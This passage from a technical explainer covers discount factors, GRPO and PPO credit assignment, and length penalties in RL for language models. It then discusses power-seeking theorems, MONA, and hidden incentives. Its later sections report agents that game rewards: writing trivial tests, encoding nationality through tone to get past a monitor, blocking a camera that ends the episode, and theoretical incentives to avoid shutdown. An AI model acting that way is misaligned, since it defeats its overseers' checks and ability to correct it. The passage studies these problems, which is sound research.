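| 1 | 0.800 | **0.820** |
| 0.99999 | 0.797 | **0.813** |
| 0.9999 | **0.769** | 0.749 |
| 0.999 | **0.536** | 0.333 |

At γ = 0.9999, the less accurate policy is already better, even though the effective horizon is 10,000 tokens, 11 times the length of the longer answer. At the breakpoint, the effective horizon is about 20,000 tokens.

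Adding n tokens is worthwhile only if it multiplies the probability of success by more than γ^(−n). At γ = 0.9999, raising that probability from 30 to 40 per cent justifies up to 2,877 extra tokens, while raising it from 95 to 96 per cent justifies only 105. A single discount factor can therefore allow longer answers to hard questions than to easy ones, if the model can distinguish them.

### Accuracy first, then length

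Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this trade-off for γ close to 1. Let p be the probability that a policy answers correctly within the token limit, and L the average length of its correct answers. Its discounted value is then approximately

p[1 − (1−γ)(L − 1)].

As γ approaches 1, the length term vanishes, so any difference in p eventually outweighs any difference in length. If two policies have the same p, the one with shorter correct answers has the higher value. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every such policy has the highest available accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

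With a token limit of H, the approximation's error is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)². For a limit of 2,048 tokens, this bound is 0.0002 at γ = 0.99999. At γ = 0.9999 it is 0.021, which is as large as the accuracy difference in the example.

The proof that a high enough γ exists requires a finite set of policies, but a model's token probabilities can vary continuously during training, so there are infinitely many policies. Ayoub and colleagues therefore apply the result to models that always choose their most likely token when deployed. They also extend Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound on the Blackwell discount factor to this case, but the states include every possible text up to the token limit, so the bound is too close to 1 to guide the choice of γ. In practice, they search by bisection for the lowest γ that preserves training accuracy.

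They describe a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting. Both methods put accuracy first if the penalty or discounting is small enough, but they differ in how they score wrong answers. Suppose two policies are correct equally often, with equally long correct answers, but one writes 2,000 tokens before a wrong answer and the other writes 100. Their discounted values are equal because a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, whereas a penalty on every token gives the second policy a higher value.

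### Results on mathematics problems

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average instead of using a critic. They discounted only the reward for correctness, not the separate reward for correct formatting, and counted only reasoning tokens towards the discount. When they counted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent, and the model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised rapid changes in the policy, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason.

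| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
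| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13 to 43 per cent shorter. Accuracy fell in three of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy losses were rare and small partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. For each model and dataset, they considered only discounts that at least matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy, then chose the one with the shortest responses. The results show that a suitable γ can exist, but they don't establish that every γ near 1 is safe.

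The large gains on the two competition tests are weak evidence that discounting improves accuracy. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain of 5.3 points means it solved fewer than two extra problems on average. The AMC results come from a similarly small test, and the training data included AMC problems from earlier years.

In the 2026 conference version, Ayoub and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K with 1 − γ between 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lower discount factors reliably shortened the responses but also made them less accurate in some runs. They attribute the lower accuracy to strong discounting, which favours shorter responses even when these succeed less often.

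That explanation doesn't work when discounting is this weak. At 1 − γ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, shortening a correct answer by 1,000 tokens raises its value by only 0.05 per cent, so an exact optimiser would give up at most 0.05 per cent of its success rate to shorten its answers by that much. Any larger loss of accuracy must come from the way the model learns.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences in length

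One likely cause is the way GRPO scales rewards. In its standard form, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + c),

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, of 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens. Without discounting, their rewards are equal and all four advantages are 0. At γ = 0.9999, the rewards range only from 0.98 to 0.95, but division by their standard deviation gives the shortest answer an advantage of about 1.3 and the longest about −1.3. Moving γ even closer to 1 leaves these advantages almost unchanged as long as c is negligible, because the factor 1 − γ cancels.

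If one of the four answers is wrong, its reward of 0 makes the standard deviation about 0.4. At γ = 0.9999, a difference of 100 tokens between two correct answers makes their advantages differ by only about 0.02. Length therefore has the most influence on questions that the model already answers correctly every time, and learning to answer those briefly could also shorten its answers to harder questions.

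When reward differences are smaller than c, the constant reduces their effect. If Ayoub and colleagues used the standard scaling, the effect of their smallest discounts may have depended on c as well as on γ. The breakpoint of 0.99995 in the earlier example applies to the exact objective, so GRPO may not switch policies at the same point.

### Agents that act over many turns

A language model can also act as an agent that repeatedly calls tools and reads the results. A step is then usually a turn, meaning one action and the environment's response. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. In one example task, the agent must move a wake-up alarm and turn off the others, and automatic checks test whether each alarm has the right setting.

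ProCredit runs these checks after every turn and rewards the agent for completing the task and for each additional check it passes. The learning signal for a turn has two parts. One compares the whole attempt's undiscounted score with those of other attempts at the same task. The other compares the return from that turn onward with the average over all turns in all attempts, and only this part uses γ.

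Ma and colleagues tested γ = 0.95 and γ = 1 with both ProCredit and GiGPO, an earlier method that compares turns starting from the same state. GiGPO uses γ = 0.95 by default, and Ma and colleagues say its developers adopted that value without testing alternatives. The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Method | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
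|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 65.1 ± 7.4 |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | **71.5 ± 0.5** | **78.2 ± 2.6** | **78.7 ± 0.9** |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 57.0 ± 3.3 |
| GiGPO, γ = 1 | 64.7 ± 5.1 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 74.4 ± 5.2 |
| GRPO, undiscounted | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |

Removing the discount raised ProCredit's completion rate by about 3, 10 and 13 points. Only the first gain is small compared with the variation between runs. With γ = 0.95, ProCredit did worse than plain GRPO on the two larger models, despite receiving more detailed rewards.

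A discount of 0.95 per turn is severe for tasks of this length. Each extra turn multiplies the value of every later reward by 0.95, even if the agent uses that turn to look up information it needs. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". Five extra turns multiply the value of success by 0.77, so an agent that already has an 80 per cent chance of success would lower its expected discounted return by taking them, even if they made success certain.

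The discount directly favoured short attempts during training. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt received the highest average turn-level credit in 92 to 94 per cent of the groups where every attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, this share fell to 5 to 16 per cent. The trained agents also used fewer turns, as the results for the 9B model show.

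| Task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed steps that medium and hard tasks require but hardly changed success on easy tasks. The claim about easy tasks is accurate for the 4B model, whose success rate on them fell by less than a point, but the 9B model's rate fell by 6.6 points.

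They compared only per-turn discount factors of 0.95 and 1, so a milder discount might shorten attempts without this loss. If a turn contains 200 tokens, a factor of 0.95 per turn corresponds to about 0.99974 per token. Measured by 1 − γ, this per-token discount is about 500 times as strong as the strongest one in the Qwen3 1.7B experiment.

### Discounting and group averages

Ma and colleagues report that two 2025 papers, *GEM* and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a discount below 1 is incompatible with group-based training over many turns. To see how a conflict can arise, suppose one attempt succeeds after 30 turns and another fails after 10, with a reward of 1 only for success. At γ = 0.95, the successful attempt's return is 1 at its last turn but only 0.23 at its first. The average return over all 40 turns is 0.39, so the first 11 turns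 of the successful attempt are below average. A method that compares turns only with this average would discourage those 11 turns, even though they led to success.

At γ = 1, every turn of the successful attempt has a return of 1, above the average of 0.75. When γ is below 1, a critic could also prevent the problem by learning that discounted values are lower early in a task. ProCredit has no critic, but the part of its signal that compares whole attempts offsets some of the effect.

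Another test by Ma and colleagues suggests that the preference for the shortest success is only part of the problem. The 35B model completed 78.7 per cent of tasks without discounting, 65.1 per cent when they applied the discount to all groups, and 74.3 per cent when they applied it only to groups where every attempt succeeded. More than two-thirds of the loss therefore came from discounting in groups with at least one failure, although the results varied considerably between runs.

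### Losing the final reward through λ

Even when γ is 1, the final reward may not reach the start of a long answer. In PPO, λ acts as a discount when the critic provides no useful information, so a reward k tokens ahead has weight λᵏ. At λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.006 after 100 tokens and 5 × 10⁻²³ after 1,000. The early tokens, where the model often chooses its approach to the problem, then receive almost no signal about whether the answer was correct.

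An accurate critic would solve this problem, but the critic has to learn the chances of success from the same final reward. If it also trains with λ = 0.95, information about that reward moves back only about 20 tokens at a time.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failure on long reasoning tasks mainly to this decay and to inaccurate initial values in the critic. It proposes a modified algorithm, VC-PPO, which trains the critic on the initial policy before that policy starts to change and uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. For example, a critic with λ = 1 learns directly from the final reward at every token, while the policy can use a lower λ to reduce noise. VC-PPO significantly outperformed ordinary PPO on tests of mathematics, programming and science. Both changes proved important in experiments that isolated them.

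A high λ also adds less noise here than in tasks with many random rewards. Each answer gets a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, so the variance of its undiscounted return is at most ¼, regardless of length.

*VAPO* (2025) keeps both changes and adjusts λ to the length of each response. Length matters because λ has its own effective horizon of 1/(1−λ) tokens. At λ = 0.95, this is 20 tokens, a fifth of a 100-token response. Covering the same share of a 10,000-token response requires λ = 0.9995. GRPO doesn't need this adjustment because it has no λ and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

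In *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026) reduce the weight of later tokens in GRPO. They leave the reward unchanged but multiply each token's contribution to the update by a factor that shrinks faster when the model is uncertain about its next token. A selective version does this only for answers that score below the group average. On GSM8K, the 3B model's final accuracy was 84.6 per cent with plain GRPO and 84.6 or 84.8 per cent with the new versions, each with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Chawla and colleagues emphasise that the selective version made the 3B model's rewards much less variable during training, but it made the 1.5B model's rewards more variable.

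### Answers that reach the token limit

A token limit can also make training favour short answers, even when γ and λ are both 1. In the earlier example, suppose one in ten of the longer answers reaches the limit before finishing, whether or not it would have been correct. If the verifier scores these answers as wrong, the longer method's measured success rate falls from 82 per cent to 0.82 × 0.9 ≈ 74 per cent. Training then favours the shorter method, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, because of the token limit rather than the quality of the reasoning.

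Treating the length limit as a real termination is a mistake only if users will allow longer answers, because the limit is then a training cut-off. Pardo and colleagues corrected for this mistake in control tasks by bootstrapping, but GRPO can't because it has no critic.

Some developers use a length limit to shorten answers. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to answers over the limit and lowers that limit in successive rounds of training. Another method, LCPO, states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. The prompt thus gives the model information about its length budget, much like an agent's observation of the time remaining.

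*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training reasoning models, argues that penalising every cut-off answer adds noise because some of those answers contain sound reasoning. It proposes two alternatives. The first, overlong filtering, masks cut-off answers so that they don't contribute to the update. This removes the noise, but it also removes an incentive to finish, because a wrong answer lowers the probability of the tokens that led to it and a masked answer doesn't.

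The second alternative is a graded penalty that starts before the limit. If the limit is L_max and the penalty begins S tokens earlier, an answer of L tokens within that range loses

(L − L_max + S) / S

from its reward. The penalty rises from 0 at the start of the range to 1 at the limit. *ReSPO* (2026) uses such a penalty with a limit of 8,192 tokens and S = 4,096, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer of 6,144 tokens therefore scores 0.5. At the limit, it scores 0, still more than any wrong answer.

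Accuracy still doesn't always come first, because the model has to continue or stop before it is clear whether its answer will be correct. Going from 4,096 to 6,144 tokens lowers the reward by 0.5 whatever the result, while a correct answer scores 2 points more than an incorrect one. The extra tokens are therefore worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. There is no penalty below 4,096 tokens, whereas a discount gives some incentive to shorten correct answers of any length.

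The penalty also has to match the scale of the reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts DAPO's penalty to agents that have different budgets and receive a reward of 0 or 1. It halves the penalty because the difference between the rewards for success and failure is half as large as in DAPO. With the full penalty, a correct answer at the limit would score 0, the same as a short wrong one.

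### Masking compared with penalties

Later experiments haven't established a single best way to treat cut-off answers. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both of DAPO's alternatives with a 3B model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, and found neither effective. Masking led to the longest responses, probably because there was no longer a penalty for running past the limit. The graded penalty led to the shortest responses, which limited exploration and performance.

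*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the better way to treat cut-off answers changed as the token limit increased. Masking them helped noticeably in the first stage of training, when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, but giving them a negative reward worked better in the final stage, when it was about 32,000. The resulting model wrote more concise answers and still performed better, particularly on programming tests. An earlier project, Skywork-OR1, found no clear benefit from masking, but tested it only in an 8,000-token stage.

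A plausible reason for the change is that a short limit interrupts many answers that would have been correct, while a long limit mostly stops answers that were making no progress. How to treat cut-off answers therefore depends on what share would succeed with more tokens, which a developer can estimate by letting a sample continue past the limit. If the share is high, scoring cut-off answers as wrong mislabels many of them, so masking them or raising the limit is better. If it is low, a penalty mostly discourages answers that would have failed anyway.

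## Horizon length and the incentives of an agent

Discount factors and finite horizons affect how long an agent works on a task. They also affect whether it benefits from avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or tampering with how its work is judged, because the rewards from these come later.

### Why far-sighted agents keep options open

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to a single end state, where it stays forever. The second leads to a junction, from which it can move to any of three other end states. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, and the agent knows all the rewards before it chooses.

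At γ = 0, the agent compares only the reward of the single end state with the reward of the junction. The two are equally likely to be higher, so the junction is optimal with probability ½. As γ approaches 1, the one step spent at the junction stops mattering and the agent heads for the best of the four end states. The junction leads to three of them, so it is optimal with probability ¾.

If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability for other values of γ is easy to find. After multiplying all values by 1 − γ, the single end state is worth its reward A, and the junction is worth (1−γ)J + γM, where J is the junction's own reward and M is the highest of the three rewards behind it. The chance that A falls below any number between 0 and 1 is that number. Since J averages ½ and M averages ¾, the junction is optimal with probability

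(1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = ½ + γ/4.

If the agent must pass through k states, including the junction, before reaching one of the three end states, the probability is ½ + γᵏ/4.

| γ | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 72.6% | 59.2% |
| 0.999 | 75.0% | 74.8% | 72.6% |

A lower γ therefore removes the advantage of distant options but not of nearby ones. The advantage also depends on the choice being irreversible.

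### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove general versions of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They take any reward function, without assuming independent rewards, and consider every way of permuting its rewards among the states. An action "tends to be optimal" compared with another if it is better in at least as many of these permutations as it is worse.

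The proof pairs each reward function that favours the single end state with one that favours the junction. In the example with γ close to 1, the single end state is the best choice only if it has the highest reward of the four end states. Swapping its reward with that of an end state behind the junction makes the junction the best choice.

One of the theorems holds at every γ from 0 to 1, but it requires everything the agent can do after the first action to have an exact copy among its options after the second, with only the names of the states swapped. The junction example fails this condition because the route to the three end states includes an extra step. It would meet the condition if the single end state also lay behind one intermediate state.

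A second theorem requires only that the long-run behaviours match, a condition that is met much more often, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward. This restriction matters, as the example shows if its five states have rewards of 1, 0.99, 0.96, 0.8 and 0 in some order. As γ approaches 1, the junction is the better choice in 90 of the 120 possible orders. At γ = 0.5, it is better in only 54, because the junction's own reward, which may be 0, then carries half the weight.

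Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state. If the agent can reach several other states and remain in them, the second theorem implies that average-reward optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. An immediate death leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes, so staying alive is optimal under most reward functions.

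They also define a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power(s) = [(1−γ)/γ] × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the optimal value, R(s) is the reward of the state itself and the average is over reward functions. With uniform rewards, the single end state has a power of ½ and the junction ¾, at every γ. The discount therefore changes how often the agent should seek power in this example, not how much power the junction offers.

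An action that leads to a state with more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which one action leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔, yet the first action is optimal with probability only ⅓. These figures fit a chain of three states in which the agent can stop anywhere but only move forward. Entering at the first state keeps all three available, instead of the two available from the second, but it is a detour if the second or third state is the best.

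### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

All of these results concern optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it.

They also acknowledge that designers try to specify a good reward function rather than choosing one at random, so some permutations are much more likely than others. Thorstad (2026) takes this objection further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do if those values were shuffled among states reveals little about its behaviour. The permutation argument needs evidence that training could easily have produced the shuffled values instead.

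Thorstad's "Dreamland" example shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how states are counted. A designer replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. By the same theorems, entering the network is now optimal for most reward functions. In the junction example, replacing the single end state with nine such states lowers the junction's probability at γ near 1 from 3/4 to 3/12. If this were a realistic prediction, it would be easy to make agents harmless. A natural reply is that the sheep-counting states should count as one because a sensible agent would value them all about equally. But this reply implies that the number of states isn't what matters, so the original argument about shutdown also needs a reason to treat the agent's other options as different from one another.

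Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than taking control from humanity. Money is useful for most people's goals, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. An agent could likewise find power useful but not pursue it at the expense of everything else it values. This limits what follows from the theorems, but it doesn't show that trained agents will have such restraint.

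Turner came to doubt the theorems' relevance for a different reason. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of the results, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He objected that the post gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. *Reward is not the optimization target* sets out his alternative. Some algorithms, such as value iteration, provably reach an optimal policy, but when a neural network learns from reward, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. The network need not end up pursuing reward, and the prospect of more reward doesn't influence its choice of plan unless training has reinforced that kind of thinking.

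*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a partial answer by showing that the tendency does not require optimality. It is enough that the decision-making process is retargetable, meaning that changing its inputs, such as the reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. For example, suppose an agent chooses the best of the four end states 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time, but averaged over all permutations of the rewards, it still ends up behind the junction 75 per cent of the time.

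This answers the objection that trained agents are suboptimal, but it does not address the objection that their goals are not random. The theorems are most useful for identifying the structure that can give a far-sighted agent an incentive to avoid shutdown. How often training produces agents that act on that incentive is an empirical question.

### Optimising one step at a time

If long horizons create unwanted incentives, one response is to shorten them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want.

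MONA trains each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Later rewards do not count, so this is training with γ = 0. The approval plays the same part as a shaping potential, with the overseer looking ahead in the agent's place. The overseer's limited foresight is part of the safeguard, since the agent gets no credit for a plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

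In a hypothetical task, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the program passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Ordinary undiscounted training adds the correctness score to the pass rate, so it favours trivial tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.5. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for correctness, which is 0.9 either way, so training gives the agent no reason to make its next step easier.

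Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In two of them, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each episode had two steps.

- **Writing tests and code.** The model wrote ten test cases, which another model checked for correctness but not for coverage, and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training produced simple tests that were easy to satisfy. It achieved a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
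- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In these artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its performance.
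- **Blocking a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, less 0.01 per step. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. With a one-step horizon and good approval, it pushed in one box, as intended.

These environments were built to make reward hacking possible, so they don't show how common it is. The experimenters also told the coding model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to improve much. In the loan task, they once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary model still hid nationality, so the pressure to hide it did not come mainly from the monitor. The experimenters suggest that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before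 training.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't discover a good plan whose early steps look useless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. Such an agent would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they considered easier to detect and correct. They present it as preparation for more capable systems.

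In the grid world, how well a short horizon worked depended on the quality of the overseer's approval. The approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended, with varying amounts of random noise added. With more noise, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to complete the task, but longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon worked without reward hacking, but a designer who can't detect the hacking would struggle to find that horizon.

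The approval also must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variation of the loan task, the overseer had a fixed copy of the model make a decision on each rewritten application, then judged the application by the result. The trained model learned to convey nationality to that copy through its tone, and the reward hacking returned even though training was still one step at a time.

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The length of a step is therefore a safety decision, because a step that contains a whole project lets the agent do within that step what MONA prevents across steps. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove only that MONA removes incentives to control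 later states and rewards.

### Does γ = 0 guarantee short-sighted behaviour?

With a discount factor of 0, each training update counts only the immediate reward, but this does not restrict what the resulting policy does. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model may learn to pursue its own goals even if training is myopic.

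Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a more specific failure. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous actions:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only when γ is above ½. At γ = 0, the agent should always defect. It then gets −½ per step, although always cooperating would give 0.

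Agents trained with γ = 0 and a simple policy-gradient method almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. It also randomly changes their learning rates. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though every individual update still used γ = 0.

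Cooperation emerges because the outer loop compares learners by their results. When compared, a learner that has been cooperating gets 0 and one that has been defecting gets −½, so the cooperator is more likely to be copied. This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step and looked only at their latest reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward already reflects the benefit. When Krueger and colleagues instead used an outer loop that adjusted learners to increase their total reward over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one.

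Cooperation could also arise without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 continued to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent could not observe its previous action, so it credited its current action with rewards that the previous one had caused. Cooperating usually brought 0 while the agent was mostly cooperating, and defecting usually brought −½ while it was mostly defecting. Mixing these rewards could make the two actions look equally good. If the agent had observed its previous action, it could have learned each entry in the table separately and found that defecting is better in both rows.

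Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperators no longer have an advantage when the outer loop compares results. Context swapping brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, but with ten learners and a comparison after every step, cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some cases.

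The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where a system predicted which articles users would click. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic and could also drive other users away. The system's own training rewarded only the accuracy of its current prediction, but population-based training favoured versions whose users had become easier to predict. Predictions became accurate sooner, while the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster and further. The simulation was designed so that recommendations would change users, so it shows how population-based training amplified that change but does not measure how large the change is on real services.

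### The horizon of selection

The selection process has its own horizon, separate from the objective's, which is the period over which developers or an automatic search measure results before deciding which model, setting or training run to keep. For example, a company could train a recommender with γ = 0 and then keep the version whose users are most active after three months. The training updates would ignore everything after the current click, but the company would still favor versions with lasting effects on users that increased their activity.

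Selection usually shapes an agent less than direct training does, because choosing the best of ten versions provides much less information than millions of updates. Population-based training has a stronger effect than a developer's occasional choice because it repeatedly copies the parameters of successful learners. The danger from selection therefore grows with the number of versions compared and rounds completed.

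The same concern applies to MONA. If a developer trains many models with it and keeps the one with the highest final reward, the selection depends on outcomes even though the approval does not. In the coding task, this would favour any model that happened to write easier tests. Choosing models by the separate, high-quality tests would avoid that problem. In a task where nobody can write such tests, the developer would have to use the overseer's step-by-step judgements for selection too.
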